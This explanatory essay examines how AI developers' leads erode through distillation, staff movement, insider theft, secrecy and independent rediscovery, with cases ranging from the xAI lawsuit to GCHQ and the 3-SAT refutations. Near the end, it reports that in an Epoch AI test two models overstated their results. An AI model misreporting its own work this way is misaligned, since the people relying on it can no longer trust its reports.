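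The amount of text a company collects doesn't show how much its models improved, though the agencies inferred the importance of distillation largely from the size and sophistication of the campaigns. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, so even ten billion distilled tokens would be less than 0.1% of that. But small amounts of text can matter a great deal late in training. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, notes that DeepSeek used about 800,000 samples in one of R1's later stages. If a sample averaged 5,000 tokens, the set would total four billion. A few billion well-chosen tokens could therefore replace one entire stage of a developer's work, but the developer would still have to do the rest.

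The evidence about R1 in particular is weak. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled American models to train R1 and V3, and list twelve of them. Most, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after R1's release in January 2025, and o1 isn't on the list. DeepSeek may have used the newer models for later versions of R1 and V3, but the original R1 could not have learned to reason from them. The agencies also date the distillation to between late 2024 and mid-2025, although Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model on the list, came out at the end of September 2025.

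More specifically, they say Moonshot AI extracted a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. In its own investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found that distillation had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial use. This is good evidence that the practice is common, but measuring its effect would require training the same model with and without the distilled text, which nobody outside the companies can do.

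Both sides have an interest in the answer. American officials can use distillation to explain why Chinese companies are catching up despite restrictions on chip exports, and Chinese developers would rather get credit for their engineering. The gap has narrowed at times. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) reports that, by one measure, it fell from nine percent to two percent in thirteen months. R1 suggests that a capable follower can do much of the work itself once it knows what to aim for. But R1 is a single case, and companies may have come to rely more on distillation since then.

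If distillation is the main reason followers keep up, a leader could widen its lead by no longer selling access to its best models. But if followers mostly rely on their own research and published papers, withholding those models would cost the leader revenue without protecting its lead for long.

American developers also imitate Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers have built products on Chinese open models. These developers can download the weights, so they don't need to distil the models.

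### What rivals can't copy

Some insights never show up in a product. If a company finds a way to halve the cost of training, its model's answers look the same. If it lowered its prices, rivals could guess that something had changed. But it could also keep its prices and spend the savings on a larger model, and rivals wouldn't know whether the better model came from a new method or a bigger budget.

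Much of the recent progress may come from improvements that rivals can't see. In Patel and Han's experiment with small models, better training data saved more compute than better training recipes, and customers never see a model's training data. DeepSeek published much else about R1 but released only samples of its data.

Rivals can learn even less from models that a company keeps to itself, because these models have no price and outsiders can't query them. A developer could use its strongest model only for its own research, much as Hanson's UberTool planned to do with its tools. Rivals might still hear that the model existed, or guess it from what the company managed to do, and they would then know that the result was possible. But they couldn't distil the model, so they would have to find the method themselves or get it from someone inside the company.

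A secret model earns no money from customers, so the developer has to pay for it in some other way. It can sell an older or weaker model and keep the best one for itself. Followers who distil the model on sale would then be copying one that the leader had already surpassed. They would be behind by at least the time between the leader finishing a model and selling it.

Followers may also lack the compute to use what they learn. Guo and colleagues concluded that reasoning like R1's depends on hard questions, a reliable way to check the answers and enough compute for reinforcement learning. The first two are fairly easy to get for mathematics and programming, but compute isn't. DeepSeek used 512 answers at each of R1-Zero's 10,400 training steps, about 5.3 million in all, and a single answer could run to tens of thousands of tokens. This was in addition to the compute used to train V3-Base.

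Distillation reduces this cost because the student model doesn't have to discover good reasoning by trial and error. Reuters noted that distillation could therefore weaken American restrictions on chip exports, but that it can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced computing power. The Chinese projects Reuters described mostly transferred selected skills to smaller models.

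Compute also matters after training, since a reasoning model does better when it can use more on each problem. With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME. Its score rose to 83% when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 attempts, and to 93% when a trained scoring system chose among 1,000 attempts. A follower that copied o1 perfectly but had only enough compute for one attempt per problem would still score 74%.

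## Staff movement and theft

A developer can avoid revealing a training method through its products, but its employees still know the method. An employee who joins a competitor may bring some of that knowledge, even without copying any files.

Explicit facts are the easiest knowledge to take to another project. For example, how much text to train a model of a given size on can be stated in one sentence. Tacit knowledge, which people teach by working together but can't fully write down, is harder to pass on. It includes a sense of which fault to suspect when a training run starts to go wrong. In 2022 Meta published the logbook its engineers had kept while training OPT-175B, a language model about the size of GPT-3. Hardware failures led them to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months, and they kept changing settings when the training became unstable. Someone who worked on that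 run probably has a better idea of what to do next time than someone who has only read the logbook.

Employees also remember what failed, which shortens a rival's search just as a revealing product does. Suppose 20 approaches look equally promising, exactly one works and each takes a month to test. Hiring someone who watched 15 of them fail cuts the average search from 10.5 months to three, even if the new employee doesn't know which of the other five works. American law can treat knowledge of failures as a trade secret, but the former employer would have trouble proving that a rival used it, because the evidence would be experiments the rival never ran.

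### The laser builders

*The TEA Set* (1974), by the sociologist Harry Collins, is the best-known study of tacit knowledge in science. It looked at how laboratories learned to build a new kind of gas laser, the TEA laser. A Canadian defence laboratory first operated one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970. By the summer of 1971, Collins had found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. He interviewed people at all of them, and later at the five North American laboratories they had learned from.

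Collins found nobody who had got the laser to work from written sources alone, though several people had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had all learned from one that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or staff who moved. Two attempts to learn from someone who had all the details but had never built the laser failed. Another British group built what looked to them like an exact copy of a working laser. It didn't work, they couldn't tell why, and they gave up.

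Scientists held some things back on purpose. One of the Canadians told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". But often the people with a working laser didn't know which details mattered. For one model, the source laboratory gave out equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely. One laboratory found the electrodes impossible to make. Another filed them roughly from templates, and an American laboratory used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that if the laboratories had talked to one another, it could have saved about six months and £2,000.

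Collins called this "a very clean result" in a later interview (Fetz and Collins). But it comes from a handful of laboratories, and he warned in the original paper that the case probably suited his argument unusually well, because the field was new and the know-how was built into visible equipment. He also didn't rule out that a laboratory could build the laser without help. One British and one French laboratory were at most six months behind the Canadians with a more advanced version.

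Only four of the twelve transfers that Collins traced involved someone moving for a long period. For the rest, visits and phone calls were enough. AI companies don't usually show competitors around their training systems, so a company that wants a rival's know-how generally has to hire the people who have it.

Copying software may also take less hands-on experience than copying hardware, because the same code does nearly the same thing on the same machines, while two electrodes made from the same drawing can behave differently. DeepSeek built R1 from its own earlier work and the general hints in OpenAI's announcement, without any known help from OpenAI's staff. A developer with enough chips can sometimes use its own trial and error in place of a rival's experience.

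### Engineers, patents and non-compete agreements

In 1999 Paul Almeida and Bruce Kogut looked for the effects of staff movement in semiconductor patents. They checked whether important patents drew more citations from later patents in the same region than chance would predict, using similar patents as a comparison. They found this pattern in some regions, most clearly in Silicon Valley. They then followed the careers of major patent holders and found that knowledge was more likely to stay in regions where engineers moved more often between local firms.

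Citations are a rough measure of what one engineer learned from another, partly because patent examiners add many of them. The choice of comparison patents matters too. In 2005 Peter Thompson and Melanie Fox-Kean reexamined a famous study that had used the same kind of comparison, and much of the local effect disappeared when they matched the patents more closely by technology. Cause and effect are also hard to separate, since an engineer may change jobs because the new employer already works on similar things.

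Ronald Gilson (1999), in *The Legal Infrastructure of High Technology Industrial Districts*, proposed that Silicon Valley's engineers changed employers so often because California did not enforce non-compete agreements. In these agreements, employees promise not to work for a competitor, or start one, for some time after leaving. Massachusetts courts enforced them, while California had refused to since the 1870s. Gilson treated this difference as a natural experiment. Silicon Valley and Route 128, the technology district outside Boston, had both been successful, but by the 1990s Silicon Valley was far ahead.

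The planner and historian AnnaLee Saxenian had already argued that job-hopping spread knowledge through Silicon Valley, and had attributed this to a more open business culture. The Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco points out that this doesn't explain where the culture came from, since firms everywhere dislike losing valued staff to competitors. Gilson thought the law had shaped the culture. Each firm wants to hire from its neighbors while keeping its own staff, so none would give up non-competes unless the others did too, as California's ban forced them to. He thought the firms gained more from what they learned than they lost in secrets, but he warned that other states might not get the same result, because weaker protection also gives firms less reason to make discoveries in the first place.

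Comparing Silicon Valley with Boston's Route 128 gives only two cases, and the regions differed in much besides their laws. Critics argue that Silicon Valley pulled ahead mostly because personal computers replaced the minicomputers that Route 128's firms made. Engineers around Boston also changed jobs and founded companies. California firms had other ways to keep employees, including deferred pay and trade-secret suits. The Boston area later did very well in the life sciences.

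Later studies give better evidence about movement itself. Michigan began to allow non-competes in 1985, apparently by accident, when its legislature repealed an antitrust law that had banned them. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming found that Michigan's inventors then changed employers less often, relative to inventors in states that still refused to enforce such agreements. In 2006 Bruce Fallick, Charles Fleischman and James Rebitzer reported that computer workers changed employers more often in California than in technology clusters elsewhere, and about as often in the rest of the state as in Silicon Valley. This suggests that California's refusal to enforce non-competes matters, though outside the computer industry Californians changed employers no more often than workers elsewhere.

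The evidence that non-competes slow staff movement is therefore fairly good, but the evidence that they slow innovation is weaker, and economists still argue about it. The finding on movement matters more for the size of one project's lead, and it applies directly to several leading AI developers, which are in or near San Francisco.

### Hiring among AI developers

Many of the leading AI companies were started by people who had left another one. All eight inventors of the Transformer had left Google by 2023. Seven of them founded companies and the other joined OpenAI. Anthropic was founded in 2021 by former OpenAI employees, including several who had worked on GPT-3 and on the laws that relate a model's performance to its size. Google had published the Transformer, and OpenAI had published much about GPT-3, so these founders took experience with them more than secrets, which in Anthropic's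 case was enough to start one of OpenAI's main rivals.

People also return to labs they have left. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in early 2025 with former colleagues. In January 2026, two of her co-founders, Barret Zoph and Luke Metz, returned to OpenAI.

The competition for staff became much more expensive in 2025, when Meta tried to catch up by hiring. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that Meta had offered some of his employees signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta hired several people who had worked on OpenAI's reasoning models, and it made Shengjia Zhao, one of the creators of ChatGPT, chief scientist of its new AI laboratory. We can't infer the value of secrets from these offers, because Meta was paying for the researchers' talent as well as their knowledge.

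SignalFire, a venture capital firm that tracks people's careers, published estimates in 2025 of how many employees stay at each company for two years:

| Company | Employees still there after two years |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% |
| Google DeepMind | 78% |
| OpenAI | 67% |
| Meta | 64% |

SignalFire also found that engineers were about eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the other way around. A flow this lopsided could widen a lead, although staff movement is usually cited as narrowing one. If the best researchers want to work where the best research is happening, the leader learns what its rivals know and gives away little in return.

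What a new employee knows about a former employer's methods also goes out of date. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was holding some of its British staff to paid non-compete agreements of up to a year. If a rival is six months behind, a researcher who joins it after a year's wait knows little about DeepMind's methods that the rival hasn't already worked out. Developers in California can't impose the same wait on people who quit, so their former staff can join a rival with knowledge that is only days old.

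Movement between neighboring companies doesn't necessarily help a rival in another country. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of DeepSeek's researchers. More than half had never left China to study or work, and only about a quarter had any American affiliation. Some senior people do move to Chinese companies, such as Wu Yonghui, who left Google for ByteDance in early 2025. But if insights spread mainly through staff movement, San Francisco's developers should have stayed close to one another while Chinese developers fell further behind, and DeepSeek's R1 doesn't fit that pattern.

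### xAI's suit against OpenAI

A company that loses people to a rival can try to stop them from using what they know. In September 2025 Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI, accusing it of a "hiring spree" meant to obtain confidential information, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Escalates OpenAI Fight With New Trade Secrets Lawsuit* (2025). At least eight xAI employees had gone to OpenAI or accepted offers there. xAI alleged that one of its engineers, Xuechen Li, uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account, and that another, Jimmy Fraiture, copied source code to his own device before joining OpenAI.

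Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing that xAI "does not point to any misconduct by OpenAI". xAI tried again, focusing on a presentation Li gave while OpenAI was recruiting him. It said his slides covered xAI's training recipes, which of them had worked best, and what had caused problems in its training. If that is right, OpenAI could have learned both what had worked and what had failed from a single job interview.

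Lin dismissed the new version in June without letting xAI amend it. In her *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend* for the US District Court for the Northern District of California, she reasoned that asking candidates about past work is a routine part of hiring and doesn't amount to encouraging them to reveal secrets. She also found that xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI's interviewers knew, or should have known, that they were hearing trade secrets. The first slide was marked "confidential", but xAI didn't say whether Li had displayed it, and the interviewers might have thought the word referred to his own agreement with OpenAI. Even if they had known they were hearing trade secrets, Lin wrote, passively receiving one isn't misappropriation under the federal law that xAI relied on.

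She didn't decide whether Li had taken the code or revealed anything in the interview, so the case isn't evidence that xAI's methods reached OpenAI. But it indicates that a company can do little if an employee takes or reveals its methods.

xAI did better against Li himself. A court barred him from working at OpenAI until xAI had confirmed that he no longer had its confidential information, and OpenAI withdrew its offer. As the lawyer Sarah Tishler observes in Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, this success made it harder to sue OpenAI, which could hardly have used Li's knowledge if he never worked there. California also refuses to assume that people in similar new jobs will inevitably use their old employer's secrets. Courts in some other states allow that argument.

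Even if a company reaches trial, it has to show that its rival used the secret. Tishler argues that this is especially hard with AI because it is difficult to trace one file's influence on a finished model. She suggests looking at how quickly the rival developed its product. In 2019 a court granted the self-driving car company WeRide an injunction partly on that basis. A competitor founded by WeRide's former chief executive had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another employee left WeRide, and an expert testified that nobody could have developed it independently in that time.

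Speed would be weaker evidence of theft by an AI developer. DeepSeek released a preview of its reasoning model ten weeks after OpenAI announced o1, but it had been working on the underlying methods for months beforehand.

Some lawsuits cost the new employer a lot. Google sued Uber in 2017, alleging that the engineer Anthony Levandowski had taken files from its self-driving car project before founding a company that Uber bought for $680 million. Uber settled for about $245 million, and Levandowski later pleaded guilty to stealing a trade secret. A settlement can discourage later thefts, but the people involved still know what they learned.

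### Theft by insiders

An employee can take a company's files without changing jobs. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, began copying confidential files in May 2022 and continued for about a year. According to prosecutors, he pasted the contents into a notes application on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, avoiding immediate detection. Meanwhile, he was secretly working with two Chinese technology companies, one of which he had founded.

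The files described the hardware and software of Google's AI data centers, including the design of its AI chips and the programs that make thousands of chips work together on one training run. In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

These files covered how to build and run the machines, not how to design a model, so they would have been most useful to a company that could make chips or build large data centers. Collins's failed laser builders suggest that a thief with full documentation but no experienced people may not get far. Ding had both the documents and the experience, because he had worked on Google's systems. Someone who takes files to a new employer can explain them, which makes a dishonest employee more useful to a rival than a hacker with the same documents.

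By contrast, someone who hid a recording device in a developer's conference room might pick up plans, results and perhaps the outline of a new method, but very little of the know-how needed to carry it out.

Nobody can tell how common theft is from cases like Ding's, because a theft becomes public only if someone notices it. The number of arrests is at best a lower limit on the number of thefts.

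### When few people understand the research

Staff movement may matter less as AI takes over research. Employees can't carry tacit knowledge of work they didn't do, and a company that needs fewer researchers has fewer people who could leave. The effect of numbers can be large. If 80% of employees stay for two years, as at Anthropic, about 10.6% leave each year. Suppose a third of those go to rivals. Each person who knows a secret then has about a 3.5% chance of taking it to a rival within a year, and if people decide independently, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.965^n, where n is the number who know:

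| People who know the secret | Chance that at least one joins a rival within a year |
|---|---|
| 5 | 16% |
| 20 | 51% |
| 100 | 97% |

People often leave in groups, as Anthropic's founders did, so the true chances would be somewhat lower. But a project that cut the number of informed researchers from 100 to five would be much safer from this kind of leakage, at least for a year or two.

A project that relied on AI researchers wouldn't be completely safe, because its remaining human staff could still carry the explicit part of an insight elsewhere. Someone who couldn't reproduce an AI's experiments could still remember the question it was working on and the answer. A rival with capable AI researchers of its own might need no more than that. An insight that no human at the project understood at all would be better protected, but it would also be hard for the project to check.

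Automation also makes theft more rewarding. Human researchers keep much of their experience in their heads, including most of what they know about failures. Automated researchers work largely in text and code, and a company will usually want to keep records of what they did. Those records could contain every failed experiment and the reason for abandoning it, which is far more than Ding could have learned about his colleagues' work. Anyone who copied them would get in an afternoon knowledge that a rival could otherwise get only by hiring many of the company's researchers.

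The weights of a model that could do AI research would be more valuable to a thief than the laboratory's notes. Stealing them would be closer to hiring the laboratory's best researcher and then making thousands of copies. The middlemen in Collins's study failed because they had the details of the laser but not the skill to build one, and a stolen model would provide much of the skill. Weights can also be copied quickly. R1's take up about 671 gigabytes at one byte per weight, so a connection that carries one gigabit per second could copy them in about an hour and a half.

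In *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues that Abiri cites, Chinese agents steal the weights of the leading American developer's model. In one of the best-known real leaks, Meta shared the weights of its first Llama model with approved researchers in 2023, and someone posted them online within about a week. Models that a company never shares are harder to obtain, and a very large file leaving the company is easier to notice than a few PDFs.

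A thief also needs chips to run a stolen model. Suppose the thief has a tenth of the leader's chips and can therefore run a tenth as many AI researchers. If research speed depended only on the number of researchers, the thief would match the leader on the day of the theft but be nine months behind ten months later. In practice the gap would probably grow more slowly, since ten times as many researchers rarely make ten times as much progress. But to keep up, the thief would still have to steal again, get more chips, or find something the leader had missed.

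## Secrecy, and what ends it

A leader that kept all its staff and files could still lose its lead if a rival made the same discovery independently. How long this takes varies widely. One family of London medical practitioners had an instrument to themselves for over a century, while two AI companies announced the same major result in computer science within about a day of each other in October 2026.

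### How companies protect what they know

Levin, Klevorick and colleagues (1987), in *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development*, asked 650 research executives in 130 American industries to rate how well various methods protected the advantage from a new product or production process, from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a 1994 survey in which managers of 1,478 American laboratories estimated the percentage of their recent innovations that each method had effectively protected.

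| Method | Products, 1983 survey | Processes, 1983 survey | Products, 1994 survey | Processes, 1994 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead time (being first) | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Patents | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Getting better with experience | 5.1 | 5.0 | Not asked | Not asked |
| Manufacturing ability | Not asked | Not asked | 46% | 43% |

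Patents protected inventions poorly except in a few industries, such as drugs. One reason is that a patent application reveals to rivals how the invention works. When Cohen and colleagues asked managers why they had not patented their most recent unpatented invention, 24% gave this disclosure as the main reason.

Levin and colleagues thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products because companies have good reason to advertise and sell a new product. They can keep quiet about how they make it. An AI model is a product and the training method behind it is a process, so a developer can sell the model widely and still hide the method.

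Secrecy also seems to have become more important between the two surveys. Cohen and colleagues compared the 33 industries that appeared in both. In 1983, secrecy was among the top two ways to protect a product in none of them, but by 1994 it was in the top two in 24. For processes, the number of industries rose from 12 to 31. They didn't know why, and they warned that the two surveys had used different scales and somewhat different questions. Japanese managers who answered the same questions as the Americans rated secrecy among the least effective methods.

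The 1994 percentages count innovations without weighting them by value. Cohen and colleagues pointed out that a method might protect only a tenth of a firm's innovations, but that this tenth could be worth more than all the rest. We therefore can't learn much from such averages about how well a company could protect one very large insight.

Secrecy also tends to work alongside other advantages. In the 1983 survey, executives who rated secrecy highly for processes usually gave high ratings to lead time and experience too. This makes sense if secrecy mainly delays rivals. While they search for the method, the company using it gets better at it, and may stay ahead for a while after they find it.

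### What trade-secret law protects

American law treats information as a trade secret if it is valuable because others don't know it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. A training recipe can qualify. The owner doesn't have to register anything, and the protection has no fixed term, whereas a patent normally expires 20 years after the application.

But the law only forbids getting the secret by improper means, such as theft, bribery or a broken promise of confidentiality. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 explicitly excludes reverse engineering and "independent derivation" from improper means. A rival that finds the same method honestly may use it, publish it or try to patent it. If the rival gets a patent, the original owner can't stop the rival from using the method, but may be able to keep using it too if the owner had already used it commercially for at least a year.

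*The role of patents and secrecy for intellectual property protection* (2023) points out that patents help when more than one firm makes the same discovery, which is when secrecy fails. Firms therefore have a reason to patent what they expect rivals to discover soon and to keep secret what they expect no one else to discover for decades. As a result, inventions that companies keep secret are probably harder to rediscover than inventions in general. AI developers have less choice, because patents protect general insights poorly.

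### Four long secrets

The best-documented long secrets include a medical instrument, a hedge fund's trading methods and two discoveries in cryptography. The length of the secret and the length of the lead are not always the same:

| Secret | When the holder had it | When others had it | What ended the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric forceps (the Chamberlen family) | Early 1600s | By 1733 | Probably leakage |
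| Public-key cryptography (GCHQ) | 1970 for the idea, 1973 for a practical method | 1976 and 1977 | Independent discovery |
| Differential cryptanalysis (IBM and the NSA) | 1974 | 1990 | Independent discovery |
| Renaissance Technologies' trading methods | 1988 or earlier | Still secret | Nothing yet |

The Chamberlens were a Huguenot family who practiced surgery and midwifery in London. One of them, probably Peter Chamberlen the elder, developed forceps that could deliver a living baby from an obstructed birth. In such cases, other practitioners often had to destroy the child to save the mother. According to the traditional story, the Chamberlens brought their instruments in a large gilded box and blindfolded the patient so she couldn't see them.

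In 1670 Hugh Chamberlen tried to sell the secret in Paris. François Mauriceau, a leading French obstetrician, asked him to demonstrate it on a woman with a badly deformed pelvis. Chamberlen failed, the woman died, and there was no sale. By the 1720s other English practitioners had forceps, and Edmund Chapman described them in print in 1733. It isn't clear how the design got out. Jean Palfyn, a surgeon from Ghent, had shown a similar instrument in Paris around 1720, and he may have invented it himself.

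The secret brought the Chamberlens royal patients and a good income for several generations, but it didn't give them a growing lead. The family could attend only so many births, and having forceps didn't help them invent anything else. They don't seem to have improved the forceps much either. About 14 years after Chapman's book, the French obstetrician André Levret published a version with a second curve to fit the mother's pelvis, which the Chamberlens had not added in over a century.

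Renaissance Technologies is the best modern example of a firm that has kept profiting from a secret. Founded by the mathematician Jim Simons, it trades on statistical patterns in prices. In *The Man Who Solved the Market* (2019), the journalist Gregory Zuckerman reports that its main fund, Medallion, earned an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, and 39% after fees. A few hundred employees have kept the firm's methods secret, although some have left for competitors and the firm has had to go to court to protect those methods.

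Renaissance couldn't compound Medallion's 39% a year until it outgrew everyone else, because its methods don't work with much larger sums. Ten billion dollars growing at that rate would become more than seven trillion in 20 years, but Renaissance has kept the fund at roughly ten billion by paying out the profits. A big trade moves the price against the trader, and trading on a pattern tends to remove it. Renaissance could use its profits to hire better researchers and buy more data, but they had a limited pool of profitable trades to find. Its income was extraordinary but stayed fairly steady relative to the size of the market.

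The two cases from cryptography are closer to insights in Yudkowsky's sense, because each applied to a whole class of problems. In 1970, James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, described how two people might communicate securely without first exchanging a secret key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical way to do this in 1973, and Malcolm Williamson found another in early 1974. GCHQ kept all of it secret until 1997.

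Two outsiders, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, published the idea in 1976, together with a method much like Williamson's. In 1977 three others, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, announced what was essentially Cocks's method, now known as RSA. GCHQ kept its secret for 27 years, but it was ahead for only about six years on the idea and less than four on the methods.

GCHQ also did little with this lead, partly because the calculations were too slow for the computers of the time. Diffie and Hellman proposed digital signatures too, which let anyone check who wrote a message. The papers that GCHQ later released contain no sign that its researchers had thought of them. Thousands of mathematicians and engineers then worked openly on public-key cryptography and turned it into something that nearly every website uses. Even if GCHQ had seen its value, its handful of researchers would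 have had trouble keeping up.

IBM researchers discovered differential cryptanalysis by 1974, while designing the cipher that became DES, the US government's encryption standard. The method is to encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way and use the differences between the results to work out the key. It works against many ciphers. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, explained in 1994 that IBM had kept it secret after talking to the National Security Agency (NSA), because publishing it would have reduced the United States' advantage over other countries in cryptography.

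Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. They found that DES resisted it much better than similar ciphers, which suggested that its designers had known about the technique. The designers' lead had lasted about 16 years, even though the government had published the full design of DES in the 1970s.

We don't know whether the NSA used those years to get further ahead, because its records are classified. One small piece of evidence suggests that its lead did not keep growing. In 1998 the agency declassified Skipjack, a cipher it had designed in the 1980s, and Biham, Shamir and Alex Biryukov soon found an attack that worked on 31 of its 32 rounds of scrambling. The NSA may have known about the attack and added just enough rounds to stop it. If it didn't know, academics had caught up in this area at least.

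As far as the public record shows, none of the four holders pulled steadily further ahead of everyone else. But their secrets weren't much like insights into AI research. Having forceps doesn't help anyone design better ones, and the size of the market limits trading profits. In the terms used earlier for a project's own progress, r was close to zero for the Chamberlens and seems to have been low for Renaissance. A method that makes AI better at finding further methods might behave differently, though the supply of chips, for example, could limit it too.

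### How often others find the same thing

In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people made independently, including calculus, the telephone and evolution by natural selection. Ogburn and Thomas thought that inventions depend mainly on what a culture already knows. Nobody can invent a steamboat before there are boats and steam engines, but once both exist, many people can think of combining them.

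Calculus was Yudkowsky's main example of an insight. Newton developed it in the mid-1660s and showed it to only a few people. Leibniz found it independently about ten years later and published it in 1684. Newton did remarkable work in the meantime, but mathematicians in continental Europe learned calculus from what Leibniz and his followers published. In the eighteenth century they moved well ahead of the British.

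The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 multiple discoveries with Elinor Barber. He reported in 1961 that 179 involved two independent discoverers, 51 involved three, 17 involved four, and a few involved as many as nine. About a fifth of the pairs came within a year of each other, but in about a third the gap was ten years or more. Merton argued that multiple discovery is the normal pattern in science. He thought many discoveries credited to one person would have been multiple if that person's publication hadn't made the others give up.

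A list of multiple discoveries can't by itself tell us how likely a secret is to be rediscovered, since it leaves out everything that only one group found. One way to estimate what is missing is to suppose that the number of groups that independently find each possible discovery follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts of separate chance events. Derek de Solla Price, a historian of science, compared Merton's data with such a distribution in the 1960s. If μ is the average number of discoverers, the chance of exactly k discoverers is

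P(k) = μ^k e^(−μ) / k!

This makes the ratio of triple to double discoveries μ/3. With Merton's 51 triples and 179 doubles, μ comes to about 0.85. There should then be about 420 discoveries with a single discoverer, alongside his 264 multiples, and about 500 possible discoveries that nobody made. If one group has made a discovery, the chance that at least one other group also makes it is 1 − e^(−0.85), or 57%.

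The estimate is rough, and it could be too high or too low. The model predicts about 11 quadruple discoveries, but Merton found 17. It predicts almost none with six discoverers, but he found eight. Some discoveries must therefore be much easier to make than others, so 57% is too high for the hard ones. On the other hand, most of Merton's discoverers published, and publication stops other people from looking. People keep looking if they don't know a discovery has been made, so a secret could be more likely to be rediscovered eventually than a published result.

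A worse problem is that history has no record of the best-kept secrets. We know about GCHQ's work because the agency chose to release it. We know what the Chamberlens had partly because, in 1813, people living in the family's old house in Essex found the instruments hidden under the floor. A discovery that someone used quietly and never shared, and that nobody else ever made, appears neither among the multiple discoveries nor among the long secrets. An exception is Greek fire, a weapon the Byzantines first used in the seventh century. They guarded the recipe so closely that it was lost, and we know about the weapon only because so many people saw it burn ships.

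The missing cases could be few or many. Counts like those of Ogburn and Merton are good evidence that independent discovery is common, but much weaker evidence that it is nearly certain. They also can't rule out that a few valuable secrets last for a very long time.

### Rediscovery by AI

In October 2026 AI produced a multiple discovery as striking as most of those on Merton's list. The problem concerned 3-SAT, in which a computer must set n switches on or off to satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three switches. Trying every combination takes 2^n steps. Researchers had found faster methods, but these still took 2^(cn) steps, with a constant c below 1. The Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999, held that no method could do fundamentally better than this.

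OpenAI announced on 26 October that its AI had refuted the hypothesis. Anthropic posted its own refutation at almost the same time. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a method whose exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n. Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had found the core of the method on 16 October with no human input. That was ten days before OpenAI's announcement, so the announcement can't have been the source.

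If Anthropic had kept this discovery secret, its lead over OpenAI would have lasted ten days at most, and it may never have had one. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, so the two refutations probably came so close together because AI had just become good enough to find them. Ogburn and Thomas explain the steamboat in the same way, as the result of a newly available ingredient. The two companies' models also have similar designs and learned from much of the same mathematics, so they are more likely to make the same discoveries.

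Other people soon simplified the result. On 28 November, Cook (2026) wrote in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that a simpler refutation was available. Researchers can often find an easier way to do something once they know it is possible.

But 3-SAT was unusually easy to race for. Every theorist knew the question, and a computer could check a model's proposed proof line by line. An AI developer looking for a better training method usually doesn't know whether one exists or what it would look like, and may need expensive experiments to test an idea. The two companies also had little commercial reason to keep the 3-SAT method secret. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's version does no better than trying every combination unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, far too many for any computer to store.

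Epoch AI tested something closer to a training secret in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found and the models had never seen. The models could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they had already been exposed to the method and still didn't fully solve the task.

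On this evidence, a developer with a new training method in 2026 had less to fear from a rival's AI than a mathematician with a new proof did. The comparison isn't quite fair, because unreleased models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, while Epoch tested public models, and on only one training method. Those models could have used any method that worked as well, so their low scores mean they found no good substitute either.

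How long a secret lasts should also depend on how much research rivals do. Suppose a rival would need ten years to rediscover a method at its present rate of research, but AI doubles the rival's rate every year. After t years, the rival has done the equivalent of (2^t − 1)/ln 2 years of work at the present rate. This reaches ten when t is about three, so the secret lasts about three years instead of ten.

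The leader is speeding up too. If its research speed also doubles every year, it gets ten present-day years of work done in those three years. A secret that lasts only a few years can therefore still be worth a lot to its holder. The leader would get less work done before the secret ended if rivals' research sped up more than its own.

### When rediscovery looks like a leak

In September 2026 Anthropic said that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defense system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had done doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work by the Copenhagen team. The team had shared that work with Claude, according to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking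 controversy* (October 2026).

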